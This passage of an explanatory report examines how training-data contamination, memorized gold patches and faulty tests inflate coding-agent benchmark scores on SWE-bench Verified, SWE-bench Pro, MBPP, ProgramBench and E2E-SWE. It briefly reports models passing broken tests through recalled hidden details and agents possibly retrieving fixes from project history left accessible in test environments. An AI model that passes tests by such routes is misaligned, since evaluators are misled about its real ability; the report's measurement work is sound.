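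Chance matches can be very common. Ramos and colleagues gave open models part of a file and checked whether they predicted the next five tokens exactly. On new projects from 2024, the models were right nearly half the time, which fits the finding that code is predictable. Only a much higher rate suggests memory, such as the 82% that CodeGen, an older model, scored on the Java benchmark Defects4J. Newer models showed fewer signs of memorizing the bug benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to those models' much larger training data. In the test by Liang and colleagues, however, the share of tasks with an exact match rose from 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

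In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) made the file test harder by requiring a model to name every file that the fix changed. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for 65% of SWE-bench Verified issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 63%. Both scored only 12% on 500 issues from five other Python projects. On SWE-rebench, whose makers keep adding recent issues, they scored between 8% and 19%.

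Some of this gap comes from the size of the fixes, not from memory. When a fix changes only one file, a model that names one correct file has named them all. On the five other projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named some but not all of the files for 31% of the issues, so at least that many fixes changed several files. On SWE-bench Verified, it did so for only 8%. By the fairer measure, which requires only one correct file, the models still scored much higher on SWE-bench Verified (71% to 73%) than elsewhere (30% to 45%).

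The gap shrank further when the models also received a list of the project's file names. They then named at least one correct file for 82% to 84% of SWE-bench Verified issues and did equally well on SWE-rebench issues from January 2025, but not on the other two sets. A coding agent can always list a project's files, so remembering where a bug is probably helps it less than these tests suggest.

### Reciting the fix

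*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026), the most recent recall test, found more recall than earlier tests. Experts showed a model a SWE-bench Verified task piece by piece, starting with its ID and a small part of the issue, and noted any correct detail the model added itself. Each model showed such recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it produced lines of the patch or details of the tests. The 65% includes cases in which a model only named an affected file or described the idea of the fix, which it can sometimes work out from the issue. For example, an issue about a database query without a username more or less states the solution. The 18% is therefore more informative, though the experiment had no unseen tasks for comparison.

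OpenAI focused on exact recall in its February 2026 audit. It used GPT-5 to prompt one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had access to the gold patch and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the solution.

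In OpenAI's audit, all three models reproduced the gold patch or specific parts of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the fix for a bug in Django's username check, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, although the fix had deleted that comment. A model can't work out such line numbers or the wording of a deleted comment through programming skill. The audit therefore shows that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks they could recall.

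### When memory helps a model pass a faulty test

The same audit found that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that requires details not given in the issue. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

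Other tests checked for fixes that the task didn't describe. One task in SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a pull request that fixed three issues. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 found hard, but it means that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, have serious flaws. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, an honest score could not exceed about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only about three points for improvement.

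Contamination also helps models more when tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes, and this knowledge let it use the name the tests required.

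OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, reports that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening several SWE-bench versions for tasks the model seems to have memorized and leaving these out of the headline scores. This approach depends on identifying memorized tasks reliably. To check for memorization, *SWE Atlas* compares successful solutions with the gold patch, the benchmark's reference solution. On refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganizes code without changing what it does, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Jaccard similarity of 0.51. This figure is hard to interpret because two good solutions to the same refactoring task will share much of their text. An agent with internet access could also have looked up the solution.

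### Do copyleft licences keep tasks out of training data?

Scale AI counted on the copyleft licences of SWE-bench Pro's public projects to keep their code out of training data. This assumes that copyleft code stays in copyleft projects. Developers who filter training data by licence usually go by the licence of the whole repository, so a copyleft file pasted into a project with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, passes the filter.

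In *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Popescu (2025) searched six code training datasets for exact copies of about 35 million files from projects with strong copyleft licences.

| Collection | Filtered by licence? | Files identical to one in a copyleft project |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack | Yes | 6.1% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 5.5% |
| The Pile | No | 22.8% |
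| CodeParrot | No | 14.3% |
| CodeClippy | No | 11.2% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 4.8% |

Filtering helps, but not reliably, since GitHub-Code has no filter and still has the lowest share. Searching the files for licence notices would also miss many copies of copyleft code. In The Stack, 16 million files had an exact copy in a copyleft project, but only 2 million mentioned a copyleft licence in their opening comment.

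Not all of these files began as copyleft code, because copyleft projects also copy files such as jQuery from permissive ones. For a benchmark, the direction of copying matters much less than how much of a copyleft project ends up in training data. Popescu found that his 10,000 copyleft Java projects held about 3.1 million distinct files, and that about 900,000 of these (29%) were also in The Stack v2, which excludes projects with copyleft licences. He found edited copies there as well.

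Popescu uses copyleft licences to help keep The Heap, a collection he built for testing models, out of training data. He reasons that developers will not want to train on it. He also compared its files with the main open training collections to find exact and near copies.

Copies of SWE-bench Pro's solutions also exist. *AgentSeal*, an audit by the makers of a contamination checker with the same name, checked all 731 public tasks and found text from the gold patch in other repositories for 234 of them (32%). *AgentSeal* warns that this is not a contamination rate. Some copies are forks or course materials, others belong to software for running the benchmark, and the audit could not establish whether any of them predate a model's training cutoff.

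Only 12 tasks (1.6%) matched the checker's own index of code likely to be in training data. The makers also report that 76 source repositories are probably in The Stack v2. The public tasks come from only 11 projects, so 76 cannot be a count of different projects, but it may be a count of tasks.

The licences may still have reduced contamination. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro in the same way as SWE-bench Verified, it found contamination much less often, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. The benchmark's newness may explain this equally well, since people had had less time to copy and discuss the tasks. Its fixes are also about three times as long as those in the original SWE-bench, so a model is less likely to reproduce one in full even if it has seen it.

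### SWE-bench Pro's faulty tests

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the benchmark much as it had its predecessor. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

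Some tests again required details that the task description left out, and some descriptions were misleading. In one task, the example text in the description begins with one space, but the tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks. The agents counted fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, but even by their count only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Lenient tests could account for many of these. In others, the model may have guessed the missing requirements or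 found the fix in the project's history, which the test environments reportedly left accessible.

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified because of both contamination and faulty tests, but its case against SWE-bench Pro was almost entirely about the quality of the tests and task descriptions. Neither copyleft licences nor private tasks could have prevented these problems. Both benchmarks turn pull requests into tests automatically, and OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, not to accept every correct solution. It now recommends that experienced programmers write benchmark tasks from scratch.

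## How much does closeness to training data raise a score?

Public benchmarks overlap with training data, and models can recite parts of some tasks, but neither fact shows how much this raises a score. The missing number in the first section's formula is *a* − *b*, the gap between a model's success on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The cleanest way to measure this gap is to train two models that differ only in their training data. Outsiders can't do that with a leading commercial model, so the best-controlled experiments use small open models, and the evidence about the strongest agents is less direct.

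### Near copies shared by training and test sets

Allamanis measured the gap within a single collection of about 112,000 JavaScript files. Researchers usually split such a collection at random into training and test sets, which leaves many test files with near copies in the training set. If 60% of the files go into training, a file and its only near copy have a 48% chance of ending up in different sets. Allamanis expected about 24% of the test files to have a near copy in the training set.

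Allamanis trained a small neural language model and scored it on the test set with and without near copies of training files. It predicted 55.1% of all tokens correctly with the near copies and 49.1% without them. For names alone, accuracy was 17.7% with them and 8.6% without, which appears to be the source of his widely quoted claim that duplicates can inflate results by up to 100%. If the near copies held about 24% of the names in the test set, the model must have predicted roughly 46% of those names correctly, more than five times its rate on the rest.

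The size of the effect depended on the task. Without the near copies, the score of a tool that suggests function names fell about six points, from 51.0 to 44.7. An autocompletion tool's score fell 12 points on names and 18 on text strings. Names and strings are the least predictable parts of code, so a model that has seen the file before has the greatest advantage there.

Splitting data by project instead of by file reduces the overlap between training and test sets. In one large Java collection, it cut the share of test files with a near copy in the training set from 24% to 9%.

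### Two models that differ only in what they saw

Developers often train a model on a large general collection of code and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a small collection for one task. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared a popular general collection with five small ones. In three of the five, 13% to 23% of the examples had a near copy in the general collection.

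They then trained pairs of models from scratch on about 129,000 pieces of code each. The two models in a pair shared 100,000 pieces. The remaining 29,000 overlapped with the small collections for one model, the exposed one, but not for the other. The researchers fine-tuned both models in the same way and tested them only on examples the exposed model had already seen. The table gives the average scores, on scales from 0 to 100.

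| Task | Full fine-tuning: exposed | Full: not exposed | Light fine-tuning: exposed | Light: not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | 87.6 | 87.4 | 70.0 | 58.8 |
| Describing Python functions | 19.2 | 19.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 |
| Describing Java functions | 18.8 | 17.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Finding Python code from a description | 79.0 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 73.9 |

Full fine-tuning adjusts the whole model, while prefix tuning, the light method in the table, leaves the model as it is and trains only a small addition. The exposed model did better in every comparison, but after full fine-tuning the gaps were at most 1.3 points, and two of the four could be due to chance. Hernández López and colleagues think full fine-tuning overwrites part of what the model memorized. The 11-point gap in translation after prefix tuning shows how much can survive without that overwriting. These small models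 went through their training data 20 times, so the exact figures are a poor guide to commercial models.

Other researchers have planted benchmark answers in the training data of general language models. According to the review in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, the benefit grows with the size of the model and the number of times an answer appears. The benefit can also fade with further training. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted answers to questions from seven benchmarks and then continued training on other text. Afterward, they could still detect a benefit for answers inserted 144 times, but not for those inserted a moderate number of times. They also found a benefit for the answers inserted least often, which they attribute to differences between the groups of questions. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), which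 studied machine translation, started every contaminated model from the same partly trained model, so the versions differed in little besides the planted examples. The larger of the two models tested gained more from contamination.

### Short problems with a match in the training data

No one has retrained a full-size coding model without a benchmark's solutions. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) instead used two families of models with different training data. They searched the Python part of StarCoder's training data and the GitHub part of the Pile, another open collection, for the solutions to MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python exercises.

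One study compared each benchmark solution with every stretch of code of the same length in the training data, then ran the 500 closest matches through a plagiarism detector that ignores names. It found perfect matches for 20.8% of the MBPP solutions in StarCoder's training data, although StarCoder's developers had tried to remove MBPP. The whole-file search by Zhou and colleagues had found matches for under 2%.

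StarCoder's largest base model solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the tenth with the closest matches in its training data, and 22% of those in the tenth with the most distant matches. The gap may partly reflect difficulty, because simple solutions are more likely to occur elsewhere. To check this, the researchers tested CodeGen on the same problems, because its training data, the Pile, contained very few of the solutions.

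| Model | 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in StarCoder's data | The other 396 |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters) | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen (16 billion parameters) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

StarCoder scored 37 points higher on the 104 familiar problems than on the rest. CodeGen scored lower on them than on the rest, so they were probably not easier, and most of StarCoder's gap must come from exposure. Without them, StarCoder's overall score falls from 41.6% to 33.8%. The inflation is therefore about eight points, which is the 37-point gap multiplied by the 21% of problems that were familiar.

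The same check doesn't work for HumanEval. CodeGen also did far better on the problems that StarCoder had seen, but about half of those were in the Pile, which CodeGen was trained on. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference arose because the problems were easier and how much because CodeGen had seen them.

Matches this short can also mislead. One MBPP problem asks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the detector matched its solution with a function called `is_simple(graph)` that has the same structure. It is hard to say whether a model that learned from the graph function had seen the answer. Exposure didn't always help, either. StarCoder had seen code like `return N - 1` many times but failed the problem that asks for the closest number smaller than *n*, so a model may know a piece of code without connecting it to the question.

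### Shallow generalization

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on some of a benchmark's problems also helps with its other problems. They used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They converted all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its earlier training data into embeddings, took the 100 closest texts for each benchmark problem, and had a language model judge whether any was a semantic duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 77.5% of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the closest text would have lowered the CodeForces figure to 28.4%, so these shares depend on how many texts are checked per problem.

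They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's problems, with worked answers from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. Besides MBPP, they used MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on exact copies and after training on semantic duplicates.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact: other half | Duplicates: trained half | Duplicates: other half |
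|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP (Python) | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The semantic duplicates for MuSR are new stories with the same clues, and those for ZebraLogic are paraphrased puzzles. On MuSR, the model gained more than 20 points on mysteries it had never seen, as many as on the ones it had trained on. But its score on another set of detective puzzles stayed the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the kind of problem in the benchmark but not at the broader skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

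The code results don't fit this description well. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised the score by 17 points on those problems and by two on the others, which looks like memorization. Semantic duplicates brought smaller gains on the trained half, but the model also improved on the other half, and its HumanEval score rose from 55.3 to 67.0. We would expect this if training on varied solutions had taught the model some programming. The MBPP results are noisy, however. The untrained model's scores on the two halves, which should have been equally hard, differed by about six points, nearly as much as the gain on the unseen half.

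To imitate realistic contamination, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 examples, 5% of which were semantic duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries. The model solved 66.4% of the duplicated half and 54.4% of the other half, compared with 50.0% for a model trained only on clean data. These scores imply gains of 16 and four points, though the paper's text gives 12 and 5.6. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3, the duplicated half gained 12 points over clean training and the other half gained nothing. The 5% rate is realistic only in a limited sense, because the researchers derived it from MBPP, whose easy functions are common on the web, and applied it to mysteries that had no duplicates in Olmo 3's training data.

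### Disguising the project

A coding agent that works on SWE-bench may recall the project from training even if it doesn't recall the fix. Chen and colleagues tested how much this helps by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, replaces a project's own names consistently. For example, if Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, file names and other names that contain "Query" change to match. The system also rewords the issue, reorders functions within files, and rewrites some code near the bug without fixing it. The program behaves the same as before, and the original tests are used to check whether the agent succeeded.

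| Model | Original project | Only names changed | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Scores fell by 6 to 14 points on the disguised projects. The Gemini model lost the most, possibly because it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop for the other three models, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. The agents also took more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps went into navigating the project. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same fix both times.

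These drops may overstate the effect of memory. A programmer who has never used Django can guess roughly what `QuerySet` does from its name, while a disguised name like `LedgerSuite` is misleading. To address this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after its release, and it solved 17.3% with or without the disguise. But that is only 19 tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

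### Reciting code and succeeding at tasks

None of those four models was among the strongest available. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested stronger ones on 280 chains of 20 requests each, in which an agent builds each change on its own earlier work. The requests came from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, and nearly all the code was older than the models' training cutoffs.

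In a test for memorization, each model saw the first 40% of a block of changed lines from a reference solution and was asked to write the rest. The same test was run on other old code from the same projects. An answer counted as near-verbatim if it was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Reference solutions continued near-verbatim | Other old code continued near-verbatim | Chains completed |
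|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% | 13.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% | 14.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.7% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 44.2% |

Fable 5 had memorized much of these projects, but it had memorized the benchmark's solutions no better than the code around them, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) points out that on SWE-bench, by contrast, models reproduce gold patches far more often than comparable code. A likely reason is that people have copied and discussed SWE-bench's tasks for years, while the chains are new.

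Models that recited more code didn't complete more chains. GPT-6 Astra recited almost nothing and did slightly better than Fable 5. The Claude models also didn't clearly do better on the projects they had memorized. Opus 5.5 scored 5 points lower on those projects than on the others and Fable 5 scored 7 points lower, while Opus 5 scored 9 points higher and Opus 4.8 scored 11 points higher. All four differences could be due to chance, and the margins of error are wide enough to hide a real effect of ten points. Stronger evidence comes from the 27 blocks that Opus 5.5 could recite exactly. When it worked on those requests as an agent, its code contained on average only 20% of the memorized lines.

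Almost all the requests are old, so this experiment has no baseline of unfamiliar tasks. It can show that reciting more doesn't help much, but not how the models would do on projects they had never seen.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Comparing older tasks with tasks published after a model's training cutoff does provide such a baseline. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues made this comparison in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose cutoff was September 2021. They used contest problems from CodeForces and puzzles from the website Project Euler, where each puzzle has a single answer, usually a number.

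GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only when the problems were from before the training cutoff. This is better evidence that training data raised its scores than a simple drop after the cutoff, because if popular problems were just easier, the pattern should have continued. The models solved none of the 73 Project Euler puzzles from after the cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites similar drops for GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model on newer problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming questions.

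The evidence for agents is mixed. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed bugs in a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) at least as often when the original fix was newer than the model. But few of the newer bugs were hard, and experts rejected every fix that one of the two agent programs produced for them, even though those fixes had passed the tests. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings. An agent running on GPT-5 scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before the model's training cutoff and 61.6 on later ones. It did worse on later tasks of medium difficulty and better on later hard ones, with wide margins of error.

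Comparing scores on older and newer tasks is a poor way to measure this effect unless the tasks are equally hard. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks. The disguise removed 11 points of that 30-point gap, so the rest comes from harder tasks or from kinds of memory that the disguise doesn't remove. Scores can differ by that much between collections of tasks anyway. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents that didn't have to build on their own earlier fixes solved 57% of the bugs from SWE-bench and 41% of those from SWE-bench Live, which collects newer issues. But they solved 74% of the bugs from SWE-rebench, which also adds recent ones.

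Researchers can reduce this problem by checking that the two groups are alike. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) does so for bugs in the Linux kernel. The fix is one to five lines long for 42% of the bugs from before the cutoff and 47% of those after it. However, 15% of the newer bugs are in parts of the kernel that the older set doesn't cover.

### Why the effects differ

Larger models memorize more. Allamanis found that the effect of duplicates grew as he enlarged his model, and the experiments with planted answers show the same pattern. But size can't be the main reason Fable 5 recites code about nine times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Their developers may have differed in how strictly they removed duplicates, or in how they trained the models to avoid reciting text. Larger models also solve more unfamiliar tasks, so familiarity can add less to their scores.

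The length of the answer matters at least as much. A model that remembers the answer to a Project Euler puzzle has solved it, and a model needs to remember only about ten lines to solve an MBPP problem. In the chains, a typical request changes 73 lines across three files, and a model would have to recall all of them and fit them into code that the model itself has since changed. In long tasks, memory is more useful for finding the right file, which an agent with enough time can do without it. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took more than twice as many steps in the disguised projects and lost only six points.

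The effect also depends heavily on the kind of overlap. Training on exact copies of a short problem and its answer helps a lot with that problem but little with others. Training on reworded versions may help with the whole benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on texts that were merely similar to the benchmark's problems, which hardly helped.

### What applies to today's best agents?

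The large effects on short problems apply to frontier models only where developers still report scores on such benchmarks. For agents that repair real projects, the disguise experiment suggests that familiarity raises scores by zero to about 14 points, roughly the range of the drops on SWE-bench Pro's private tasks. That estimate comes from weaker models. The best models explore for longer, which should reduce the effect, but some have also memorized more.

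OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and exact recall can still matter for those tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the top score had reached 97% by September 2026, so the best model must have passed at least 67 of them. It may have passed some because it is good at guessing what a test expects, but up to 13 points of its score could depend on knowledge that the task descriptions don't supply.

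Shallow generalization is harder to rule out. Developers now train agents on large numbers of artificial tasks modeled on SWE-bench, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* mentions one project, SWE-smith, that generates them for this purpose. Agents could get much better at these tasks, in which an issue describes a bug and hidden tests check the fix, without improving as much at other programming. No published experiment has measured whether this happens in a leading model. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge an objection to this concern, that developers may deliberately aim to cover every common task in training. If they succeed, the higher scores reflect a real improvement for anyone whose work consists of such tasks.

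## Can models build software that has no near copy?

In most of the benchmarks discussed so far, the model changes a project it has probably seen. In 2026, several groups published benchmarks in which the agent writes a whole program, and some of these groups checked how much of the program the agent had copied.

These programs are new only in a limited sense. Researchers need a correct version to check an agent's work against, so they ask for software that already exists. The agent may write code that nobody has written before, but somebody else chose which features to combine. There is less evidence about new combinations and new methods, and most of it comes from other kinds of work.

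### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 open-source programs and removed the source code. An agent receives the documentation and the compiled program, which it can run but not open. It must then write its own version, in any language, without internet access. Hidden tests compare the two versions' behaviour. The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts video and audio, and their median length is about 8,600 lines.

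In May 2026 none of the nine models tested fully rebuilt a program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for six of the 200 programs. GPT-5.5 later became the first model to fully rebuild one, according to an interview published by Snorkel AI, a data company. The program was cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters like those in the film *The Matrix*.

GPT-5.5 has passed at least one ProgramBench task, so *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* goes too far in arguing that nobody could pass the benchmark as built. Yang and colleagues also found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. But the pass rule is severe, because a rebuilt program must pass every test and the median program has 770. A version with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all only 46% of the time.

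MirrorCode sets the same kind of task under more generous conditions. The research group Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and compression tools, and the agent's version must print exactly what the original prints. The agent sees about two thirds of the tests and can check its code against them any number of times. The hidden third prevents it from passing by storing the expected answers.

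Agents can also spend far more on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench, but on MirrorCode it worked for 14 hours and spent $251 to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that the best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only a test of a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job.

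The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 solved an average of 56% of MirrorCode tasks at launch in June, the best of three models. Epoch's current leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and uses different budgets, so its scores aren't comparable. ProgramBench and MirrorCode use different programs, but Opus 4.7 scored 0% on ProgramBench, so a zero there is weak evidence that a model cannot write a whole program. ProgramBench agents stopped voluntarily in 98% of runs, mostly long before the limit of six hours or 1,000 steps. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step.

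### Searching AI-written programs for clones

Neither benchmark's scores show whether a successful agent wrote a program or reproduced one from memory. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *E2E-SWE* by running a clone search on the agents' code.

Their benchmark has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, each based on a public GitHub project. The agent starts with an empty folder and a written specification, typically about 17,000 characters long. It has four hours, without internet access, to produce a complete project that installs and works. Engineers wrote the hidden tests from scratch with the help of a language model, and then wrote the specification to cover everything the tests check. A typical task has 38 tests, and the agent must pass them all.

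The E2E-SWE specification states what the program must do, so an agent does not have to discover this by experiment, as it does on ProgramBench. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt no program on ProgramBench but solved 22.6% of the E2E-SWE tasks. The best model on E2E-SWE, Claude Opus 5, solved 67.7%.

To look for copying, Ding and colleagues calculated the containment of the agent's code in the original project, which is the share of the agent's 12-token sequences, counting repeats, that also occur in the original. Agents usually wrote much less code than the original developers, so an agent's code can have high containment even if the agent reproduced little of the project. For example, if an agent writes 2,000 sequences and 1,900 of them occur in a project that has 20,000, the containment is 95%, although the agent has reproduced less than a tenth of the project.

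The table covers eight of the 13 models. The share of tasks solved is an average over four runs, while the containment figures come from one run per model. The last two columns count tasks out of 186.

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
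| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 22.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

Fable 5's highest containment on any one task was 98.4%. On 156 of the 186 tasks, at least half of its code did not match the original, but 30 tasks above 50% is far too many to be chance. Gabel and Su searched thousands of projects and found that only about 8% of the median C project matched other software in sequences of 20 tokens with the original names. Sequences of 12 tokens match more easily, and the specification fixes some of the names, so a containment of 10% or 20% could arise without copying, but 98% could not.

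Cuadron and Gupta found a similar difference between developers when they asked models to continue old code. Fable 5 recited far more than GPT-6 Astra. Recitation therefore varies by model, and a contamination check on one company's models is weak evidence about another's.

To test whether copying raised the scores, Ding and colleagues compared the success rate on tasks above 50% containment with the rate on all other tasks. Opus 5 did 9.6 points better on the copied tasks, Opus 4.8 did 5.3 points better, and Fable 5 did 0.6 points worse. With only 24 to 30 copied tasks per model, each difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the experiment can't rule out a large benefit from copying.

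Even a large benefit from copying would not change the total much, because the copied tasks are a small part of the benchmark, 13% for Opus 5. If Opus 5 had solved those 25 tasks at the same rate as the others, its score would have fallen by about one point. If we counted them all as failures, its score would still be at least 54%. GPT-5.6 Sol gives stronger evidence, because it solved 61% of the tasks and never exceeded 14% containment.

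Containment misses some kinds of copying, though. Changing one name in a copied passage changes all 12 sequences that contain it, so a type 2 clone with a new name every dozen tokens would score zero. The search also covers only the project the task was based on, so an agent that copied from a rival library, or from a version of the project in another language, would look original. Low containment therefore rules out long verbatim copying from the reference project, but not the recall of its logic that Meeus and colleagues measured.

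### Does seeing the source help an agent rebuild the program?

Vetto, a company that has built 50 tasks modelled on ProgramBench with stricter quality checks, argues in *ProgramBench Vetted* that memory matters less here than people might expect, because a model may have seen a program's source during training and still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's observed behaviour. Vetto compares this with the "Reversal Curse", the finding that a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't answer the question in the other. For example, a model may be able to name a celebrity's mother but not the celebrity when given the mother's name.

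The comparison fits an agent that has only strange outputs to work from, but it fits less well when the agent knows what it is rebuilding. Public repositories usually contain the documentation next to the code, so training connects the two, and an agent that reads a manual may recognise the program. On E2E-SWE, agents received only a specification, yet three Claude models wrote code that was more than 97% contained in the original on at least one task. Vetto's argument is therefore wrong as a general rule, although it may hold for most tasks, where even these models mostly wrote their own code.

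Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch concludes that memorization did not dominate the results, but cannot rule out that it contributed. It expects the agents' ability to rebuild programs to carry over to unseen code.

The successes support that conclusion better than the failures do. A famous program has more copies online, which makes it easier to memorize, but it may also be larger and harder to rebuild, so a model could benefit from memory and still fail. Even the successes are not conclusive, because a model that cannot recite a program may still have learned how it works. Epoch also keeps three of the 25 targets secret. This stops developers from training on those three tasks, but it doesn't remove the programs' code from the training data if that code is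 public.

### Writing in a different language

Requiring a language other than the original's also blocks recitation. If a program exists only in C, an agent that must write it in Go can't paste what it remembers, because the tokens are different.

Yang and colleagues required all nine models to use a different language from the original program's, expecting this to prevent them from reciting code. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did clearly worse, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other four barely changed. The rule probably mattered only in some runs, since agents had already chosen a different language half the time when they were free to choose.

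A drop under this rule also doesn't prove recitation. Opus 4.6 got worse, yet none of its E2E-SWE solutions had more than a third of their code contained in the original. The rule may have ruled out a language better suited to the program. It may also have helped the GPT models by steering them to a language they write more reliably. Python's share of the solutions rose from 36% to 51%.
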